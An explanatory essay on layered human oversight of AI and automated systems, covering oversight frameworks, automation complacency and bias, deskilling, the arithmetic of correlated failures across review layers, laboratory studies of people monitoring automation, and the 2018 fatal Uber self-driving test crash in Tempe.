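# Layered human oversight of AI systems and the skills overseers need

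## Layers of oversight and what an overseer does

Human oversight of an AI system means having people watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations that use AI for consequential work seldom leave this to one person. They have someone watch the running system, someone else review its records, and a committee, a board or an outside regulator oversee both, so that an error one of them misses can still be caught by another. Each such person, team or body is a layer of oversight if it has its own view of the system and its own power to intervene. An overseer is anyone whose assigned job is to watch the system and step in when needed. The operator is the overseer closest to the system, who can act on it while it runs.

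Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a radiology department that uses software to look for brain bleeds on computed tomography (CT) scans. The software marks suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding and moves worrying scans up the radiologist's worklist. Suppose it misses a small bleed because the patient moved during the scan. The scan then waits unmarked in the ordinary queue. The radiologist may still see the bleed when she opens the scan, write it into the report, call the neurosurgeons and log the discrepancy. Or she may take the missing flag as reassurance and pass the scan as normal.

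The hospital's clinical safety officer reviews combined data on how often the software raises an alert, how often radiologists overrule it, which incidents staff have reported, and what changed after the last update. The officer does not watch individual radiologists read scans. The officer can learn almost nothing from one missed bleed, but a run of them from the same scanner is worth taking to the radiology governance committee. The committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients, and the department's clinical lead can suspend it for the affected diagnoses and report the fault to the vendor.

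The radiologist can save the current patient but cannot repair the software, and the committee acts only in time to protect later patients. This arrangement also has a weakness, because much of the officer's evidence comes from radiologists' corrections. If radiologists stop noticing misses, they make fewer corrections, and the software appears on a dashboard to have improved.

### Monitoring and intervening

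Gaube and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, developed their framework at a 2025 seminar. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because it must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to glance at the screen is not overseeing the system. Somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation.

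Intervention is any act that changes what the system does, including correcting an output, stopping the system, retraining it or withdrawing it from use. It also includes escalation, which means passing the problem to a layer with more authority, information or time.

The framework divides oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight watches individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before harm occurs. The radiologist does this.
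- Systemic oversight looks across many cases for drift, bias or recurring error, and changes the system or the way people work with it. The safety officer and senior radiologists do this.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators do this, and they can order retraining, restrict use or withdraw certification.

The layers work at very different speeds. In another of the paper's examples, a person with diabetes wears a pump that doses insulin automatically. The wearer checks glucose readings several times an hour and can override a dose. Clinicians review the records about once a quarter and adjust the therapy settings. The manufacturer updates the firmware when the records or an incident show a need for it.

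Overseers in each layer follow the same loop. They monitor the system, assess the risk in what they find, decide whether to act, and intervene or leave things alone. An intervention changes the system, which then produces new evidence, and the loop starts again. Overseers also have to consider whether that evidence is reliable.

For the loop to work, five conditions must hold. The relevant information must be available to the overseer, who must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. Finally, there must be a feasible intervention that addresses the risk in the time left without unacceptable drawbacks. In the case of the missed bleed, oversight can fail at any of these points. The scan may be too blurred to show the bleed. The radiologist may look elsewhere, or see a bright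 patch and mistake it for harmless calcium. A junior doctor may see the bleed but hesitate to contradict the software, or nobody may be free to give a second opinion. The best reason to keep the conditions separate is that extra training fixes some of these failures but not others.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding such a risk on paper is useful, but the evidence for the framework is modest because the exercise does not show whether organisations that use the template suffer less harm.

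Gaube and colleagues place their three layers within a larger hierarchy from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), which drew on decades of industrial safety research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. The hierarchy starts with the hazardous process and the staff who run it and rises through management and the company to regulators, industry associations and government. Laws, regulations, company policies and work plans pass down through it, and each level has to interpret them for its own circumstances. Logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass up.

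Rasmussen also warned that technology changes faster than management does, and management faster than law. He estimated that regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. He treated safety as a control problem in which each level acts on what it can observe, and wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A ministry or board has a poor measuring channel if it learns of failures only through summaries prepared several levels down.

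### Approving, supervising and governing

People often use the phrase "a human in the loop" for quite different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose telling them apart by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate, as when a program waits for permission before it sends a payment. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch. A program with an almost identical screen might have a switch instead, sending the payment in ten minutes unless somebody objects.

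A supervisor at a switch who stops paying attention lets errors through by doing nothing. An approver at a gate still has to click, but after two hundred similar requests may do so without considering the request. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests for permission is called approval fatigue. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who rubber-stamps every decision is in the loop without overseeing anything, and that a well-prepared supervisor at a switch may protect people better. That seems right, though a gate at least guarantees a pause in which someone could check the request.

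One person can hold both roles. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. The driver cannot influence emergency braking as it happens, and can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand, if the manufacturer allows it. A radiologist who must sign each report and also monitor the software is in a similar position. Baum and Laux worry that the person who keeps a process moving loses the distance needed to criticise it. One of their remedies is layering, in which an independent overseer higher up has the distance that the operator lacks.

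A committee that governs the software, by deciding which patients it may assess or reviewing a month of its results, changes the conditions for later decisions rather than intervening in individual decisions as they are made. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use separate terms for these two kinds of work. They call it "control" when people or technical limits prevent failures before or during operation, and mostly reserve "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. By these definitions, the radiologist's work is mostly control and the committee's is oversight.

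Gaube and colleagues' broader use of "oversight" is more convenient where several layers share one job, but the narrower usage guards against treating oversight as a substitute for control. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control somewhere beneath it. A committee that spots a danger but cannot get the software switched off can only document the danger. They also cite management research which found that company boards cannot carry out control, monitoring and oversight all at once. Boards instead depend on assurance, in which someone independent checks that the people managing a risk are managing it as they claim.

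Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement. They distinguish between errors that reviewers miss through a slip and errors they miss because they do not understand the system well enough to recognise that kind of error. Adding layers of review helps with slips, but not with a gap in understanding that every reviewer shares.

### Why attention and skill fade

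To take over from a system, an overseer needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Systems that usually work well tend to erode it. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less after it has been reliable, and so missing its failures. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or failing to act without one, despite contrary evidence. The radiologist who skims unflagged scans after a year without a miss has become complacent. She shows automation bias if she looks directly at signs of blood and still reports the scan as normal because the software didn't flag it.

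Complacency and automation bias both have a long experimental record, which Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency in novices and experts alike, chiefly when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and training and instructions did not prevent it. It influenced teams as well as individuals, so adding a second overseer may not solve the problem.

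Deskilling is a slower process, in which people lose an ability through lack of practice once a machine does the task. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to handle the rest, above all emergencies. But the operator built the skill for emergencies by running the plant every day, which the machine now does.

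Bainbridge's argument covers several kinds of skill, starting with manual control. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects. An expert who has only watched for months may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily recall what they use often, and because such knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone called to a sudden emergency has no time to do this, and takes over when the plant is behaving strangely and operating it takes more skill than usual.

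Bainbridge did not think it was enough for an operator to watch the system and call a supervisor when something looks wrong. Citing studies of vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not fix this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. The supervisor also cannot take over without practice, so escalation may pass the problem to someone with more authority who is equally out of practice.

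An organisation usually automates a decision because the machine makes it better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check it. The checker cannot retrace every step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the organisation automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how useful that check is.

Bainbridge suggested ways to keep operators skilled without abandoning automation. They could take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. She also recommended training in general strategies, because operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. The paper is an argument supported by scattered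 studies, and it applies unevenly to AI. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the software's answer stays in practice, but one who only reacts to flags does not, even if she signs every report.

### How layers combine

Engineers have long compensated for unreliable parts by adding layers of protection, an approach they call defence in depth. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have adopted it too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI invoke it. Their paper is about technical methods for making AI safe, but the same reasoning applies to human overseers.

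A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten can be far safer than that or ten times riskier, depending on how often they fail together. If their failures are independent, so that knowing one has failed tells you nothing about the rest, the failure rates multiply and all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with only one of them. Real organisations fall somewhere between these two extremes, which Dung and Mai use to show that the benefit of defence in depth depends on how far failures coincide.

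An invented example shows how much the middle ground matters. A company's AI system prepares payments to suppliers and gets 1,000 of them wrong in a year. A clerk checks every payment and misses 10% of the errors. A manager then misses 20%, and the treasury department, which looks over each batch before the bank receives it, misses 50%. If the three fail independently, the share of errors that passes all of them is

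0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01,

or 10 wrong payments a year.

Now add a shared cause of failure, meaning one condition that makes several layers fail together. Here it is the rush at the end of each quarter, when 100 of the 1,000 errors occur and everybody is hurrying. The clerk then misses 55% of errors, the manager 65% and treasury 95%. In ordinary weeks they miss 5%, 15% and 45%. Over the whole year each layer's miss rate is exactly what it was before, so an audit that scored the layers one at a time would find no change. Within each period the failures are still independent, which gives

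- ordinary weeks: 900 × 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.45 ≈ 3 errors paid
- quarter-end: 100 × 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 34 errors paid

The total is 37, nearly four times the first estimate, and almost all of it comes from a tenth of the errors.

The problem shows up in a layer's conditional catch rate, which is the share of errors missed by the other layers that this layer catches.

| Layer | Share of all errors it catches | Share it catches of errors the other two miss |
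|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 90% | 70% |
| Manager | 80% | 49% |
| Treasury | 50% | 13% |

Treasury, the last layer, catches half of all errors, but the clerk or the manager also catches most of those. Of the 42 or 43 errors per thousand that get past both, treasury stops between five and six. When failures are not independent, the overall miss rate is the first layer's miss rate, multiplied by the second's miss rate on errors the first missed, and then by the third's on errors both missed. Here that is 0.10 × 0.425 × 0.87, or 37 in a thousand.

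This changes which checks are worth adding. A fourth check with the same habits as treasury would lower the total only from 37 to about 34, although it would halve the losses if its failures were independent. A weaker check that catches only 30% of errors, but catches them equally well in a rush, would lower the total to 26. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that, in research, a safety technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest is often more valuable than a more reliable one that fails when they do. Layers can even do better than independent ones if one of them looks specifically for what another tends to miss.

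Like a deadline, a common source of information can be a shared cause, as when the safety officer's dashboard depends on the radiologists' corrections. Baum and Laux describe a subtler case in intensive care, where a clinician who has worked with a warning system for years comes to judge risk by the same factors its models use. She may overrule the system often and still have little chance of noticing a danger that its models leave out.

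Rasmussen's candidate was pressure to save money and time. In his analysis of the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people in different places made decisions about the ship's design, loading, timetable and docking procedure. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see the whole picture. He argued that the damage builds up unnoticed because, where several defences overlap, a breach in one has no immediate visible effect while the others hold. People learn that they can skip a check without visible consequences, and under steady pressure to economise, the defences weaken together. A year without an accident is therefore weak evidence that every layer is working. To find out, an organisation has to follow the same errors through all its layers, planting some if necessary, and record who catches which. Researchers can now do this analysis with real data on people who approve the actions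 of coding agents.

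## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

A checker's miss rate depends on how the machine has behaved so far and on what else the checker has to do, although the payment example treated it as fixed. Psychologists have been measuring both effects since the early 1990s. They usually seat volunteers at a simplified cockpit or control room, give them an automated aid that mostly works, and count what they miss when it fails.

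### Missing failures while busy with something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a desktop flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. A technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives more detail on the main experiment, which had 24 adults. The simulation belongs to a family of cockpit tasks that researchers still use. For example, *The Effect of Flight Expertise and Automation Reliability on Task Performance* (2026) compares flight experts with novices on these tasks.

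Each participant did three tasks at once, in separate windows on the screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges. When a gauge's pointer moved off centre, a computer normally lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer failed to detect the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

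Sixteen such faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the computer caught 14 of the 16 in every block, and for others it caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The researchers told all participants that the computer was not completely reliable, that they had to catch whatever it missed, and that they should concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

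In the first block the groups did not differ significantly. After the fourth block, the people with the alternating computer caught more than 80% of the failures, while detection in the constant groups stayed low. It made no significant difference whether the constant computer missed two faults per block or seven. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off. People who had worked with a constant computer then improved, but did not catch up with the others.

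Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simpler explanations, since both groups had been equally good at watching the gauges by hand and responded equally fast. They favoured an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people who meet a device that behaves the same way every time form a view of it early and then stop revising it. On this account, people keep revising their view of a computer if its performance varies.

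The person and computer together also caught more faults when the computer's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. The constant group combined people who had the good computer with people who had the poor one, so the result does not show that an operator would be safer with a worse machine.

When people had nothing to do except watch the gauges, Parasuraman and colleagues found that they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the computer's reliability. So the failures were easy enough to see. Busy people seem to take attention from the gauges because neglecting them has no obvious bad effect. A target visibly drifts away within seconds if nobody steers, but a neglected gauge sits under a green light, and the computer usually deals with it anyway.

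### Following wrong advice

Participants in the 1993 study could only fail to notice something. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied people using a computer that also told them what to do, which allows both forms of automation bias. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the computer did not announce, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong instruction.

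Eighty students steered with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and named the button to press. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could do either, and had told them that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, gives the average scores.

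| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, but the group as a whole still did better than the students without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where it failed. If a mistake on one of those twelve is more than about twice as serious as an ordinary mistake, the aid does more harm than good. An average accuracy score doesn't show this because it counts every event equally.

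On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can hand a job to a machine without believing the machine is especially good at it.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference to either kind of error, even though both members of a pair were told to monitor the instruments. The co-pilot also had multiplication problems to work through, to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties. Both people were therefore busy and relying on the same aid's announcements, so when it stayed silent, both were liable to miss the same problem. Skitka reports that a companion study with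 pilots in two-person crews found the same bias.

### Looking without seeing

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains errors of omission, errors of commission and complacency largely by where people direct their attention. An overseer who relies on a machine gives less attention to the information that would expose its mistakes, and the size of this effect depends on the person, the workload and how reliable the machine has been. Expertise offers limited protection on this account, because experts can't apply their knowledge to a gauge they aren't attending to.

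*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave trained pilots a simulated icing emergency and an aid to help them handle it. Pilots did much better with the aid than without it when it was right, but worse when it was wrong. They often followed a wrong recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice hurt their performance more when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

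Manzey and colleagues studied what happens just before someone accepts a wrong recommendation. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supply. To check a diagnosis, the students had to click on each reading they wanted to see, which then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore tell from the click log which readings each student had checked.

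The first time the aid gave a false diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had skipped readings they needed to prove it wrong. The other 11 had opened all the necessary readings and followed the diagnosis anyway. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings stopped making sense, but the 18 spent no longer than they did during routine checks on other days.

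In a follow-up with 88 students, the researchers froze the simulation right after each student accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven accepted the diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. Four others had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly, and three of those remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the screen had shown one far below normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

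These numbers are small, but they matter a good deal for how an organisation audits its overseers. A log of opened files or a completed checklist proves that someone called up the information, but not that they took it in. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators who copy figures into a logbook. Asking people occasionally what they have just seen would be a better test.

### Long watches and rare errors

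Bainbridge pointed out that attention fades on a long, uneventful watch even without a competing task. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have observed it in people who look for computer intrusions, supervise semi-automated trains, or run industrial processes.

This need not contradict the 1993 finding that people with only the gauges to watch did well, because those people worked in half-hour sessions and the computer left several faults for them to catch in each one. Their success is weak evidence that people would stay alert while supervising a system that fails once a month, which is a much duller and harder job.

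The rarity of bad outputs is a problem even for an overseer who never tires. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, distinguishes a person's ability to tell good from bad and the amount of suspicion they need before acting. Suppose an overseer reads 10,000 outputs of an AI system and finds each one more or less suspicious. Her suspicion follows one bell curve for good outputs and another for bad ones. The curve for bad outputs peaks two standard deviations higher, but the two overlap. She flags every output whose suspicion level is above a threshold.

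If she sets the threshold halfway between the peaks, she flags 84% of the bad outputs and 16% of the good ones. When half of all outputs are bad, 84% of her flags are right. When only 1% of 10,000 outputs are bad, she still flags 84 of the 100 bad ones, but she also flags 1,571 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 5% of her flags are right.

To make the best use of her impressions, she should flag an output only if its appearance is more likely for a bad output than for a good one by at least the factor

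(1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where *p* is the share of outputs that are bad. If half are bad and both mistakes cost the same, the factor is 1, which puts the threshold halfway. If 1% are bad, it is 99, and she has to become far stricter.

| Share of bad outputs | Threshold | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
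| 50% | halfway | 4,207 of 5,000 | 793 of 5,000 | 84% |
| 1% | halfway | 84 of 100 | 1,571 of 9,900 | 5% |
| 1% | strict | 10 of 100 | 5 of 9,900 | 67% |

With the strict threshold, she makes the fewest mistakes possible, 95 in total, 90 of which are bad outputs she lets through. If she had flagged nothing, she would have made 100. She can tell good outputs from bad as well as before, but her review is now almost worthless because errors are rare.

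The second half of the formula offers a solution. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should return to the halfway point, where the overseer makes 84 catches and raises 1,571 false alarms. An organisation that wants those catches must give the overseer time for the false alarms and not treat them as poor performance. The same arithmetic applies to automatic alarms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, observe that designers often set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. The resulting false alarms lead people to neglect the system, a problem the paper calls disuse.

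### Training people on failures

Warnings help less than one might hope. In her experiment with pairs, Skitka also varied what she told the students beforehand. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another that they had to. A third group also had to check, and received a short lesson on errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions.

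Neither the order nor the on-screen prompt had a detectable effect. The lesson reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not help them catch events the aid failed to announce. This may be because students had nothing to remind them of the lesson when the aid gave no instruction.

A group in Berlin used the space-capsule simulation to let trainees experience automation failures. In an early experiment with 24 participants, some practised with an aid that occasionally gave false diagnoses, while the rest were only told that it might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that trainees who had seen false diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more when the aid reported no fault. About a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong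 diagnosis in the test.

Bahner and colleagues then reversed the design. They analysed data from 23 engineering students, all of whom knew that the aid could fail. During practice, one group's aid gave no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenters told these students afterwards how many faults they had detected. The other group's aid caught all ten. In the test that followed, the aid worked for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had experienced missed alarms, 18% overlooked this fault, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned.

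By the second missed alarm, the gap had almost closed (18% against 22%). The second group had learned from one real failure what the first group had learned in training, but training has the advantage that the first failure can do no harm.

But practice with missed alarms only made people watch for missed alarms. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the pattern is similar to that of the earlier experiment, where practice with false diagnoses improved only the checking of diagnoses.

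The best support for this kind of training comes from the 88 students tested by Manzey and colleagues. Half of them received a false diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave all 88 a false diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 who had seen an earlier one followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Among students in the longer sessions, those who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. They kept this up through 20 correct diagnoses in a row, even as their stated trust in the aid gradually recovered, so a trust questionnaire would have been a misleading guide to when to repeat the training.

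Later work from the same laboratory therefore agrees with the first experiment, within limits. The participants were engineering students, and their training had to last hours, whereas Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years outside the laboratory. The benefit is also narrow, which is a more difficult problem for AI oversight. An afternoon of training can cover a capsule with nine possible faults and an aid with two functions, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that no trainer has thought of, so failure drills can prepare its overseers for only some of them.

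Temporarily returning a task to people also helps them detect automation failures. Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) found that people detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with an automated system. Some of them then did the task by hand for ten minutes, and detected significantly more failures once the automation was back on. This result supports Bainbridge's proposal for regular hands-on control, and gives a reason for it besides preserving skill.

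Manual practice protects skill too. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one aid only diagnosed faults, a second also listed repairs for the student to carry out, and a third carried out the repairs itself once the student confirmed them. Only the students with the third aid failed to improve at controlling the capsule manually over the session. They could still diagnose faults as well as the other students, perhaps because they still had the aid's diagnoses to check.

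### Is it rational to check less?

There is a serious objection to calling any of this complacency. Checking takes time and attention, and checks on a system that seldom fails rarely find anything wrong. A sensible person should therefore check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, and will sometimes miss a failure as a result. So one cannot tell from a miss alone whether the person was careless or unlucky.

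The objection can be made precise. A check is worth making if

chance that something is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Moray and Inagaki argued that calling someone complacent requires a standard for what that person should look at. Someone is complacent if they check less than the standard requires, whatever happens afterwards. Bahner and colleagues applied this idea by comparing each student's clicks with the readings needed to verify a diagnosis.

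The 1992 data provide a rough test of whether people were weighing the benefits of checking against its drawbacks. If they were, those whose computer missed seven faults per block should have checked more, and detected a larger share, than those whose computer missed two. There was no significant difference. If the people whose computer had constant reliability had neglected the gauges to do better at the other tasks, their steering or fuel management should have been better. Parasuraman and colleagues found no such gain, so these people seem to have detected fewer faults without doing better at anything else.

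I would not call that decisive, if the question is whether any individual behaved irrationally.

The experiment had only 24 participants, and small samples can hide real differences. The researchers asked people to concentrate on the other two tasks and did not say how serious a missed fault would be. They recorded key presses but not eye movements, so nobody knows how often each participant looked at the gauges.

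The click logs from Berlin provide better evidence, and some of them support the objection. During the session, students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening more than 90% of the essential ones, as an efficient checker would. However, students with the most automated aid did not fully check the hardest faults, where checking meant operating the controls and watching the effect. That could be complacency, or a reasonable response to a laborious check.

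Optimal sampling can justify leaving a reading closed, but it is a much weaker defense of the students who opened a reading and didn't take it in, because doing that takes nearly as much effort as a proper check and protects nobody. The wrong instructions in the 1999 experiment are an intermediate case. The correct information was on the same screen, but reading it meant looking away from the joystick task for a moment.

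Even where checking less is rational for the overseer, it may be wrong for the organisation. Every check takes the overseer time and effort, while patients, passengers or customers suffer most of the harm from a missed failure. The safety driver in Tempe, doctors who accept wrong AI advice and programmers who approve one request after another all face some version of this imbalance. Telling them to be more careful doesn't change it. Removing competing tasks, making checks quicker and allowing time for false alarms all reduce what overseers give up by checking.

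## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted it with its own sensors and software. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, sitting in the driver's seat. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

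The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its investigators had the car's data and video of the road and the driver's seat, so they could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail.

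### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | |
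| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds no room to steer around it, and suppresses braking | |
| about 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict its path. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Neither prediction fit a person walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

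Uber suppressed the braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, or braking that began more abruptly than Uber allowed, the software waited one second, during which it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator got no signal that the wait had started. After the wait, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the wait ended a fifth of a second before impact.

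The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 versions and cutting the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, got similar results on a closed course with a real car and a dummy.

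### The operator and the empty seat

With the car's factory automatic braking off, only Vasquez could have intervened in time. The NTSB found that the street lighting was adequate and that she had a clear view of Herzberg throughout. Even a careful driver might not have looked that way until the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. Allowing for this, investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

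Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at the speed limit to cover a third of a mile. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account for the entire trip.

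Her lawyers disputed what she was looking at. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, they said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a staff messaging app on a work phone on her knee. In that version, Uber's own communications distracted her. But she had earlier told investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she was using the car's tablet, which had logged no input from her. She pleaded guilty, so neither account was tested at trial.

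She had completed at least three weeks of training, in a programme that used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers. Uber's rules required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She had also completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and on the night of the crash the car had prompted her to take over only once, 19 minutes earlier. People in the laboratory experiments missed failures under these conditions, and the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency."

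That label fits imperfectly. The volunteers in those experiments neglected a gauge while doing other work the researchers had given them, whereas Vasquez apparently put on a television programme in breach of a rule she knew. The NTSB itself described the 26.5-second look as deliberate. Still, other operators broke the rule too. Uber seldom checked, but it caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Another operator, Adam Caplinger, talks about his dismissal in Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). He had reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light. When managers showed him the video, he saw himself still typing as the car drove on, which he did not remember doing.

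Caplinger took that photograph on his first day alone in the car. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat called out cyclists, pedestrians and signs, and a colleague with a laptop checked whether the software had detected them. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the note-taking and that the change let it run more cars. Some staff told Wired they had heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denies that cost played a part.

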